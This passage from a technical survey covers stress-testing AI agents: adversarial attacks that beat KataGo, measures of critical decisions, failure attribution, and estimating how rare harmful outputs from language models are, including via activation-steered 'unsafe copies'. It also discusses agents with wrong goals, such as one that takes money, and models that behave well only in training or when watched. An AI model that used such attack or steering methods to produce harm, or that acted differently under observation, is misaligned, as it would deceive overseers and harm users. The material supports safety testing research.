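Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In *iterated adversarial training*, an adversary and a victim took turns improving for nine rounds. At each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers attacked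 each system with newly trained adversaries:

| Defense | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
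| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer trained only briefly and the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The extra training needed to attack the transformer took less compute than the transformer's own training.

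In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones. It then needs to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with that rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

The defenses helped somewhat. The ninth victim beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary's win rate against it fell from 81% to 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits. But the extra training seems to have made the victim a weaker player, since it lost 66% of games to the undefended KataGo at that setting.

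The cyclic attack kept returning in slightly different forms, with a longer ring or a smaller group inside it. A person would see these as the same problem, solved by capturing the group inside before losing the ring. The networks had learned to handle the rings in their training data without learning the general idea. A tester who finds a failure, trains it away and reruns the old test would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

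The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not the only cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. But self-play doesn't seem to be the only cause either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network entirely on games between strong human players, and the original cyclic adversary still beat it in 70% of games that began with a ring already on the board. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers reduced this to 24%, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it. According to the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the KataGo project has since released transformer networks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses circular groups as one of the areas where Go programs still struggle.

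The adversary's starting point also affected which attack it found. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of an adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack. Most adversaries that started from cyclic ones stayed cyclic. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to get variety. Its method, MADRID, searches directly for many different situations in which a multi-agent policy does badly, without training an opponent.

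### How much an attack proves

The *exploitability* of a policy is how much more an ideal opponent could earn against it than under perfect play by both sides:

exploitability = (best average score any opponent can get) − (score under perfect play)

Nobody can compute a victim's exploitability in Go, but any adversary provides a lower bound, because the ideal opponent does at least as well. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and perfect play earns each side 0.5 on average. If an adversary wins 97% of games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

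An adversary's 47% win rate gives no useful bound on how far the victim falls short of perfect play, since two perfect players would each win half their games. But that win rate against a superhuman program is still alarming if amateurs can beat the adversary. This is why Wang and colleagues also require that the adversary lose to some opponent that the victim would beat. Tseng and colleagues propose a related test of whether an ordinarily skilled human who took over at the right moment, without hindsight, would consistently have done much better than the program.

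If an attack fails, the agent may be robust, or the tester may have trained the attacker badly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 attackers, each with different settings, against each of six defended agents. These attackers altered what the agents observed instead of playing against them. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defense were mostly not the best against another, so a tester who reuses old settings may miss a weakness. The number of attackers also matters, and earlier studies tried as few as 30, according to the paper.

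Training against a wider range of opponents can make an agent harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a new exploiter against each of several frozen policies and found that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained in two-player games. Language models are also vulnerable to opponents that adapt. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), an attacker revised its strategy after each match against a fixed strategy. Fixed strategies from eight different methods all lost value in the early rounds.

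### Reachable does not mean likely

A successful attack proves that some sequence of legal moves leads to a failure, but not that anyone will make those moves. The adversary reaches the weak spot far more often than ordinary opponents would. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. The chance of reaching them in ordinary play must therefore have been very small.

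In principle, importance weights could correct for the adversary's unusual play. But the tester would have to know how often ordinary opponents make the same moves, and that can change quickly. Suppose 1 opponent in 100,000 knows the cyclic attack and wins with it 90% of the time. In a million games, KataGo would lose about nine this way. If the attack spreads to 1 opponent in 100, KataGo would lose about 9,000, although its policy is the same. A low failure rate therefore gives little assurance when people gain something by causing the failure. For failures that nobody is trying to cause, a tester still needs an estimate of the rate.

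### Rewarding failures of goal

These attacks mostly exposed failures of skill. In the games it lost to the cyclic attack, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. It was trying to win and misjudged the position. The pass attack is harder to classify, because KataGo played as if hopeless stones would be removed before counting, as is the convention among human players.

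The adversary gets the same reward however the agent loses, so its training doesn't favor finding failures of goal. A tester can change this by rewarding one kind of failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this with a model that generates moves in a board game. The adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply, whether or not that move helps the adversary win. Illegal moves are still failures of skill, but a tester could similarly reward an adversary for making an office agent misuse payments. Language-model investigators learn in a similar way to elicit behavior that a tester has described.

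In games that aren't zero-sum, rewarding the adversary for the victim's low score can also lead it to sabotage the game instead of exposing the victim's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a game where players collect coins. The plain adversary collected none, so every victim scored zero and the test couldn't show which victims were weak. The paper's modified attacks prevented this sabotage and found weaknesses.

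If the tester has a guess at the proxy goal, a better reward would be

(regret on the intended goal) − (regret on the proxy goal)

A hypothetical second player in CoinRun can move the coin, dig pits and build walls. Getting the coin earns 10 points under the intended goal, and reaching the right-hand end earns 10 points under the proxy.

| What the second player does | Points the agent misses | Regret on the intended goal | Regret on the proxy | New reward |
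|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the coin, and the agent runs past it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Digs a pit, and the agent falls in | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Walls off the coin completely | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain adversary would be equally rewarded for all three. The new reward favors only the first, in which the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

When nobody can name the proxy, the tester has to check the agent's skill another way, for example by rewarding the adversary only if the agent handles the same situation correctly when a supervisor is clearly watching. The tester must also rule out failures caused by the adversary deceiving the agent. The easiest way to make an office agent misuse payments may be to forge an approval, which would show that the agent can be fooled but not that it pursues money. The reward should therefore count only transfers that the agent had enough information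 to recognize as unauthorized.

Even with the right reward, the adversary can't learn much if none of its attempts during training make the agent misbehave, because they all get no reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the adversary first against versions of KataGo that were easier to beat. For goal failures, this method has the same limit as the continuation approach, since weaker versions may not yet have the goal in question.

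## Identifying the decisions on which the outcome depends

A tester can also look for critical states and check what the agent does in them. Unlike training an adversary, this search can start before the tester has seen any failures, but it requires a way to measure how much each choice matters.

### Measures of criticality

Most measures start from *action values*. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many agents learn to estimate these values during training.

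Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one:

criticality(s) = (highest Q(s, a)) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions)

Suppose a car has four possible actions. On an empty road they are worth 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The average is 9.85, so the gap between the best action and the average is 0.15. When the car ahead brakes hard, braking is worth 10 and the other three actions are worth −90 each. The average is now −65 and the gap is 75.

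Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of Q(s, a) with every action equally likely. They call the top 10% of states critical, so their method always finds some, even where nothing can go wrong. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, subtracts the worst action's value from the best one's, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains. The measures can disagree:

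| Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.0125 |
| 10, −90, −90, −90 | 75 | 100 | 1,875 |
| 10, 10, 10, −90 | 25 | 100 | 1,875 |
| 10 for 999 actions, −90 for one | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The last row resembles an opportunity for misconduct, with many harmless options and one terrible one, yet its best-minus-average gap is smaller than the empty road's. Subtracting the worst value instead of the average avoids this problem. But a language-model agent could do something terrible in almost any state, such as insulting a customer by email, so nearly every state would count as critical. A tester probably has to compare only actions that the agent might plausibly take.

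Huang and colleagues' other measure needs only the policy. It is the *entropy* of the agent's choice, which is low when the agent strongly prefers a few actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely actions give an entropy of 2 bits, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.24 bits. This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always picks the same action in a given state, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness. Even so, they found action values more reliable, because the policy could raise its entropy through quirks of the simulator without really varying its behavior.

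The *Deep State Identifier*, which Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs neither action values nor a record of the actions. One network learns to predict an episode's total reward from its video frames. A second network learns a *mask*, which gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Its training has three aims:

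- The frames with high weights should be enough to predict the reward.
- There should be as few of them as possible.
- The remaining frames should be useless for predicting it.

In a game where the agent fetches a key to reach a locked room, the mask agreed well with human labels of the critical moments, with an F1 score of 80%. This score combines the share of flagged frames that were correct with the share of critical frames found.

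A frame can predict the outcome without containing a decision that matters, as in the last moments before an unavoidable crash. Liu and colleagues therefore also disturbed an agent's actions in the 30 Pong states their method rated highest. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, compared with 65 when the best earlier method chose the states.

The ratings didn't carry over well to other agents. When the mask was trained on one agent's episodes, disturbing a different agent in the states the mask picked lowered the win rate by only 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 points for random states. A mask trained on several agents did much better, with drops of 77 to 85 points. A tester who reuses a list of critical states from an earlier version of an agent may therefore do worse than one who picks states at random.

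### Showing critical states to people

Huang and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a robot by showing them what it does in the states it treats as critical. In their first study, 72 people judged a Pong player. Some saw a set of critical states with one deliberate error, either a wrong action or a missing important state. People who saw the wrong action trusted the player significantly less. The missing state hardly changed people's ratings, although there were weak signs that they would take control more often. This is a problem for finding misgeneralization because an agent with the wrong goal may not treat an important state as critical.

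In the second study, 60 people compared two driving agents with similar crash rates, one per 700 time steps for the first and one per 640 for the second. The second agent failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. People who had seen ten critical states from each agent were significantly more willing to take control from the second agent than from the first, but people who had watched a one-minute drive or seen random states were not.

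HIGHLIGHTS makes short video summaries from the most important states in simulated runs, along with what happened just before and after each one. A variant limits near-duplicates by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. These summaries have helped people understand what agents can do, but *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that agents of very different ability can look alike in them, because they may act similarly in the most important states. That paper compares agents using states where they disagree. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related criticism that states with the largest value gaps tend to show an agent at its best.

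### Testing where decisions matter

If most choices have little effect on safety, a tester can skip most states. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, turn this into a procedure that can prove an agent safe. They need a written safety rule and a model of the environment that lists every state and the probability of every transition. They rank each state by

rank(s) = (highest e(s, a)) − (lowest e(s, a))

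where e(s, a) is the chance of obeying the rule after action a if the agent then acts as safely as possible. Suppose an agent stands beside a slippery tile next to lava. Turning away leaves a 100% chance of avoiding the lava, and stepping onto the tile leaves 80% at best. The rank is 0.2.

The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Find out what the agent does in the highest-ranked states.
2. Fix those actions in the model and remove the alternatives.
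3. Calculate the best and worst chances of obeying the rule from every state, allowing any behavior in states not yet tested.
4. Mark a state as safe if even the worst chance is high enough, and as unsafe if even the best chance is too low.

In a lava world with 196 states, this procedure needed only 33 queries to the agent to prove 145 states safe and the other 51 unsafe. Querying the agent in random states took almost 196 queries to do the same. When the procedure finds an unsafe action, the states that lead to it move up in the next ranking, so the search works backward from an accident toward decisions that could have prevented it.

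Pranger and colleagues also tested controllers that other researchers had designed to fly a drone safely among buildings. In a model with 25,517 states, they found 15 where the drone acted unsafely although a safe action existed. At a higher level of wind noise, they found 775. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar important states and tested only 20% of each group. This needed up to five times fewer tests but lost the guarantee, because an untested state may differ from the rest of its group, and a divergence point could easily be such a state.

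The proofs hold only for the model of the environment, and the method currently requires a deterministic agent, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. An office agent's environment is usually too open-ended to model fully, since nobody can list every email it might receive, and the agent itself is usually not deterministic.

### Whose values?

Pranger and colleagues calculate which decisions matter from a rule that people wrote. The other measures often rely on values that the agent learned, which may be wrong in the states where a tester needs them. A critic learns from the states visited during training, so its estimates for rare states are largely guesses. It may also have learned to value a proxy for the intended goal, as the CoinRun critic did.

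The agent's own values show what matters for its proxy. In these invented CoinRun states, reaching the coin (the intended goal) or the right-hand end (the proxy) is worth 10, and a short delay costs 0.1:

| State | Values for the coin | Values for the right-hand end | Gap for the coin | Gap for the end | Do the goals disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | run 10, jump 9.9 | run 10, jump 9.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |
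| A pit ahead | run 0, jump 10 | run 0, jump 10 | 5 | 5 | no |
| The coin on a ledge above | run 0, jump 10 | run 10, jump 9.9 | 5 | 0.05 | yes |
| A one-way fork, with the coin below and the end above | drop 10, climb 0 | drop 0, climb 10 | 5 | 5 | yes |

Each gap is the value of the best action minus the average value of the available actions. The pit is critical for both goals but isn't a divergence point, because both goals require a jump. The ledge is a divergence point, but under the agent's own values its gap is as small as on flat ground, because collecting the coin only briefly delays reaching the end. The fork has the same two gaps as the pit, so a tester who knows both gaps still has to check which action each goal favors, for example by measuring regret.

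An agent may also have *blind spots*, where it acts wrongly because it can't tell important situations apart (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, 2019). For example, an office agent that handles approved and unapproved transfers identically would give both the same values, so neither would stand out.

A threshold can also miss harm that builds up gradually. An agent that loses 0.1 in each of 100 decisions does as much damage as one that loses 10 in a single decision, but no state on its path looks critical.

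The agent's values are still useful. If the gap at a state is large for the intended goal but small for the agent, the agent doesn't treat an important state as important. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that doesn't consider it critical to stop at a red light. They leave open whether to trust an agent that performs well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspect it will probably fail in situations outside its training. The CoinRun agent supports this suspicion. If a tester could read the values of an agent that wants money, the moment it could take some would also stand out in those values.

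It is safer to get the values from another source. A tester can train a separate model on the intended goal, using data that includes unusual states, or ask people. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a human trainer rate each state from 0 to 1, much as a driving instructor tells a student to watch out without saying what to do. In their shooting game, it was enough to treat all states as critical until the shot and none as critical afterward. An agent that used this rule reached an average score of zero after about 100 episodes instead of 1,400. This shows faster learning, but not that people would recognize an unfamiliar danger.

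### Where a language model's answer forks

With a language model, a tester can estimate the effect of a choice directly by returning to an earlier point in the text and sampling new continuations. The tester needs a way to judge the results, but doesn't need learned value estimates.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for every token of GPT-3.5's answers. At each position they took up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then calculated how likely each final answer was at that point:

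P(answer) = Σ P(token) × P(answer | token)

A sudden change in these probabilities suggests a *forking token*. For one question, the correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney, and this remained the most likely answer until the model named Mia Sara in its first reasoning step. After that, the model almost always gave the wrong answer.

Some forks occurred at seemingly trivial tokens. In a word problem about electricity use, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". The share of answers with at least one clear change ranged from 0% in a coin-flipping task to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of names. Bigelow and colleagues warn that safety tests could give misleading results if harmful behavior also depends on a single token.

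Analyzing one answer took about a million tokens. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation, *pivotal token search*, which uses binary search to find tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct solution. The developers used these tokens as training examples. The search finds all of them if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout, but otherwise it can miss some. For example, if the chance rises from 50% to 90% and then falls back to 50%, it is the same at both ends of the passage, so the search may not check the tokens in between.

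Reasoning models write long solutions, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead. They studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started from the point just before it. They used only replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little. They measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

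importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) × ln [P(answer without it) / P(answer with it)]

If the model gives one of two answers 90% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it, the importance is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had identified calculations as most important instead. The answer may depend on a calculation that was already inevitable once the model had chosen a plan. Resampling reveals this because the model usually does the same calculation again.

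The same techniques could locate the point where an office agent decides to take money, but only once the tester has a run in which both outcomes are fairly common. If misuse follows from a given point once in 100,000 attempts, 30 or 100 continuations will almost certainly show none. Bigelow and colleagues would also exclude any alternative token with a probability below 5%.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

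Researchers call identifying the step responsible for a failed run *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives a similar definition and notes that this approach assumes an oracle that knows the right action at each step.

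Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, giving GPT-4o the whole log at once did worse than picking a step at random. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

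Results improved greatly in 2026. In June, *FALAT* (2026) reported 46.0% step accuracy on runs by automatically designed teams and 29.1% on runs by a hand-built one. In August, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reached 50.0% by filtering out irrelevant steps before diagnosis. In October, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% on Who&When and identified the right agent 72.3% of the time.

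Their method maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the ranked films at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the error.

Deng and colleagues also reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but these runs seem much easier to diagnose. With the same model, reading the whole log at once scored 69.7% on them, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that the creators of Who&When Pro inserted a single error into each run. Artificial errors may stand out, which could explain the difference.

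That paper's main criticism is that many methods define the cause of a failure as a step whose correction would change the outcome, but never correct that step and rerun the agent. The model's internal activity is not an easy substitute for rerunning it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that this activity only partly distinguishes the steps that cause failures from the others, although further training on labeled failures can make better use of it.

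Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do run the correction. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated retailer's back office. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The simulator returns to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is

(success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action repeated)

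Subtracting the success rate with the old action removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on another try. If four of five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five with the old, the score is 60 percentage points. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant. There were five failures that no model could repair.

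This test may not find the earliest cause, since a later action may also prevent the failure, but it is harder to game. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing datasets. In their own test, forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

They also had five models supervise runs as they happened. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. People decided in advance which actions to check, so this simple measure of criticality doesn't depend on the agent's values. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of the five at live supervision, so a model that can explain a failure afterward may still not recognize the critical decision in time.

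All these failures were unintentional mistakes, which one correct action can fix. An agent whose goal is to get the money may try again. Suppose taking the money costs the company 100, and an agent forced to refuse once will take it at the next opportunity 99% of the time. The forced refusal reduces the expected loss by only 1, so the decision looks almost unimportant when a tester replays the run with the same agent. If a trustworthy agent took over after the refusal, the difference would be 100. To find the decisions that matter for an agent with the wrong goal, a tester therefore has to replace the agent for the rest of the run, not just one of its actions.

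## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare output

Resampling a language model's answers a few dozen times cannot measure how likely very rare actions are, so researchers have adapted importance sampling and multilevel splitting to estimate their probabilities. They have an advantage over engineers who test cars because a language model computes a probability for every token it might produce. A tester who can read these probabilities can calculate exactly how likely any given answer is, and therefore how much weight to give it in the estimate.

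Most methods look either for rare inputs or for rare answers to a single prompt, but not both.

### Inputs that produce a given token

Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs in a very simple setting. They fed random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, to small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each model always emitted the token with the highest *logit*, the score a model gives each possible next token. They tried to estimate how often a model would emit a chosen target token.

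To get reference answers, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They chose up to 256 target outputs per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is too few for naive sampling to find most targets even once. The reference answers are rough for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion output turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

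Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* favors input tokens that raise the target's logit. It uses the model's gradients to estimate each token's effect, then multiplies the token's natural probability by exp(effect / T), where a smaller T favors helpful tokens more strongly. It still draws every token independently.
- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs where the target's logit is high. It can therefore find combinations, such as a target that scores well only when the last two input tokens match.

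Their other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability from ordinary inputs without finding any that produce the target. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally, and the final ones determine the logits. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits the final activations into two parts, a and b, and assumes that they vary independently. The a from one input could then equally well have occurred with the b from another, so n inputs provide n² combinations:

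estimate = (number of combinations a + b that produce the target) / n²

With 65,000 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to producing a target with probability p, the method needs roughly 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p. When p is one in 100 million, that means 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over naive sampling.

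Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for an exact estimate and depends only on the ratio between the two. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
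| Independent token gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Even so, a score of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Only the Metropolis–Hastings method stayed as accurate on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suspect this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

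The scores also make the methods look more practical than they are. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, which a tester with a real model would not have.

### Estimating a probability without an example

Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one input that causes the behavior. In their example of a hash function, no feasible search can find an input that produces a particular code, but treating the code's bits as random and independent gives its probability. Quadratic logit decomposition also assumes independence instead of needing examples of the behavior.

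The estimate is only as good as that assumption. Suppose someone secretly altered the model to output one particular code whenever the input contained a common greeting. Treating the output as random would then underestimate that code's probability by many orders of magnitude. To avoid this, the tester would have to know enough about how the model works to notice the exception.

If the assumptions do hold, developers could also use extrapolation to make a model safer, by training it to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, even one that nobody has ever seen. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Wu and Hilton also hope to apply such estimates to models that behave well only during training.

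In their experiments, however, the independence assumption limited the method. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more samples but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces this assumption with multilevel splitting inside the network. The method fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs cause, then moves a population of simulated activations in stages toward the region that produces the target.

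The paper also introduces a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty is the integral of

(t − p) / (t + ε)^α

as t runs from p to q. The small number ε prevents an infinite penalty. If α is above 1.5, underestimating costs more than overestimating by the same factor, and if it is below 1.5, the reverse is true. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives Wu and Hilton's score.

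The best method depended on how the penalties for underestimates and overestimates compared. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition could win because it tended to estimate too high. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, though it might not suit someone who has to investigate every alarm.

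Unlike splitting among inputs, splitting among activations may give the tester a probability but no example to examine, because the simulated activations need not correspond to any real text. The estimate also depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far from typical activations, where there is little data to fit it to.

### Searching with nothing but prompts and responses

All these methods need access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this requirement with RARETRAP, which only sends prompts and reads responses. They could therefore test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models.

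Splitting works best when the tester can make small changes to an input, which is hard to do with text. RARETRAP represents each prompt as a short list of random numbers. It turns the list into text using a second language model's *embeddings*, which assign each token a position in space. For each place in the prompt, the numbers determine a point in that space, and RARETRAP chooses the nearest token. The tester can then adjust the numbers slightly and keep the changes that lead to more severe behavior.

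The researchers found responses that were extremely long or kept repeating themselves, and estimated their probability with as few as 200 evaluations. Splitting suits these behaviors because they come in degrees, whereas an office agent's decision to take money may not.

The procedure does not ensure that the chosen tokens form a sensible request, so the prompts may be very different from those people send. The estimates also varied substantially with the model that supplied the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities should serve as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

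### Rare answers to the same prompt

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely, but often doesn't eliminate them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-ranked token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

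To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by *activation steering*. They took the model's average activations on unsafe examples and subtracted its average activations on safe ones. While the copy writes an answer, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations, and a larger multiple makes harmful answers more common. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as

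P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the unsafe copy)

With 1,000 answers per request, these estimates mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 answers by the original models. Across all tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and it helped most when these behaviors were rare.

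The researchers could not check much smaller probabilities. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 reference answers include only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful reference answers.

The researchers had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million. With one rewording it was 19%. In naive sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A tiny probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because users will ask for the same thing in many different ways.

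The estimates also depend on the judge, another language model that decides which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model will appear to have a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. To measure rates near 1 in a million, a tester needs a judge that wrongly flags fewer than 1 harmless answer in a million.

### How small differences build up over a long answer

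The unsafe copy assigns slightly different probabilities from the original model at every token. The weight of an answer is the product, over all its tokens, of the original's probability divided by the copy's. If the original's probability is 1.05 times the copy's at every token, a 100-token answer has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

In a real answer, some ratios will be above 1 and others below, but they do not fully cancel out. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.0025 with every token. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. After n tokens, it is the actual number of samples divided by 1.0025ⁿ.

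| Length of the answer | Weight if every ratio is 1.05 | Effective share of samples if ratios vary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 130 | 78% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 10²¹² | 1 in 70 billion |

At 10,000 tokens, the estimate depends on a few enormous weights that the tester will probably never see, so it will usually be far too low.

Angell and colleagues limit this problem by letting the unsafe copy write only the beginning of an answer. The original model writes the rest, so every later ratio is exactly 1. This should work well if a model that has started to comply usually continues, but less well for an agent that has to make several unlikely choices far apart. The researchers can also blend the copy's probabilities with the original's at each token, and they use the cross-entropy method to choose the settings.

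### Training the unsafe copy

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* goes further and trains the copy's weights. Angell and colleagues need examples of unsafe behavior to create their copy, and such examples may be as hard to find as the rare event itself. Iterative Unalignment instead needs a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. Training increases

signal − λ × (difference between the copy and the original)

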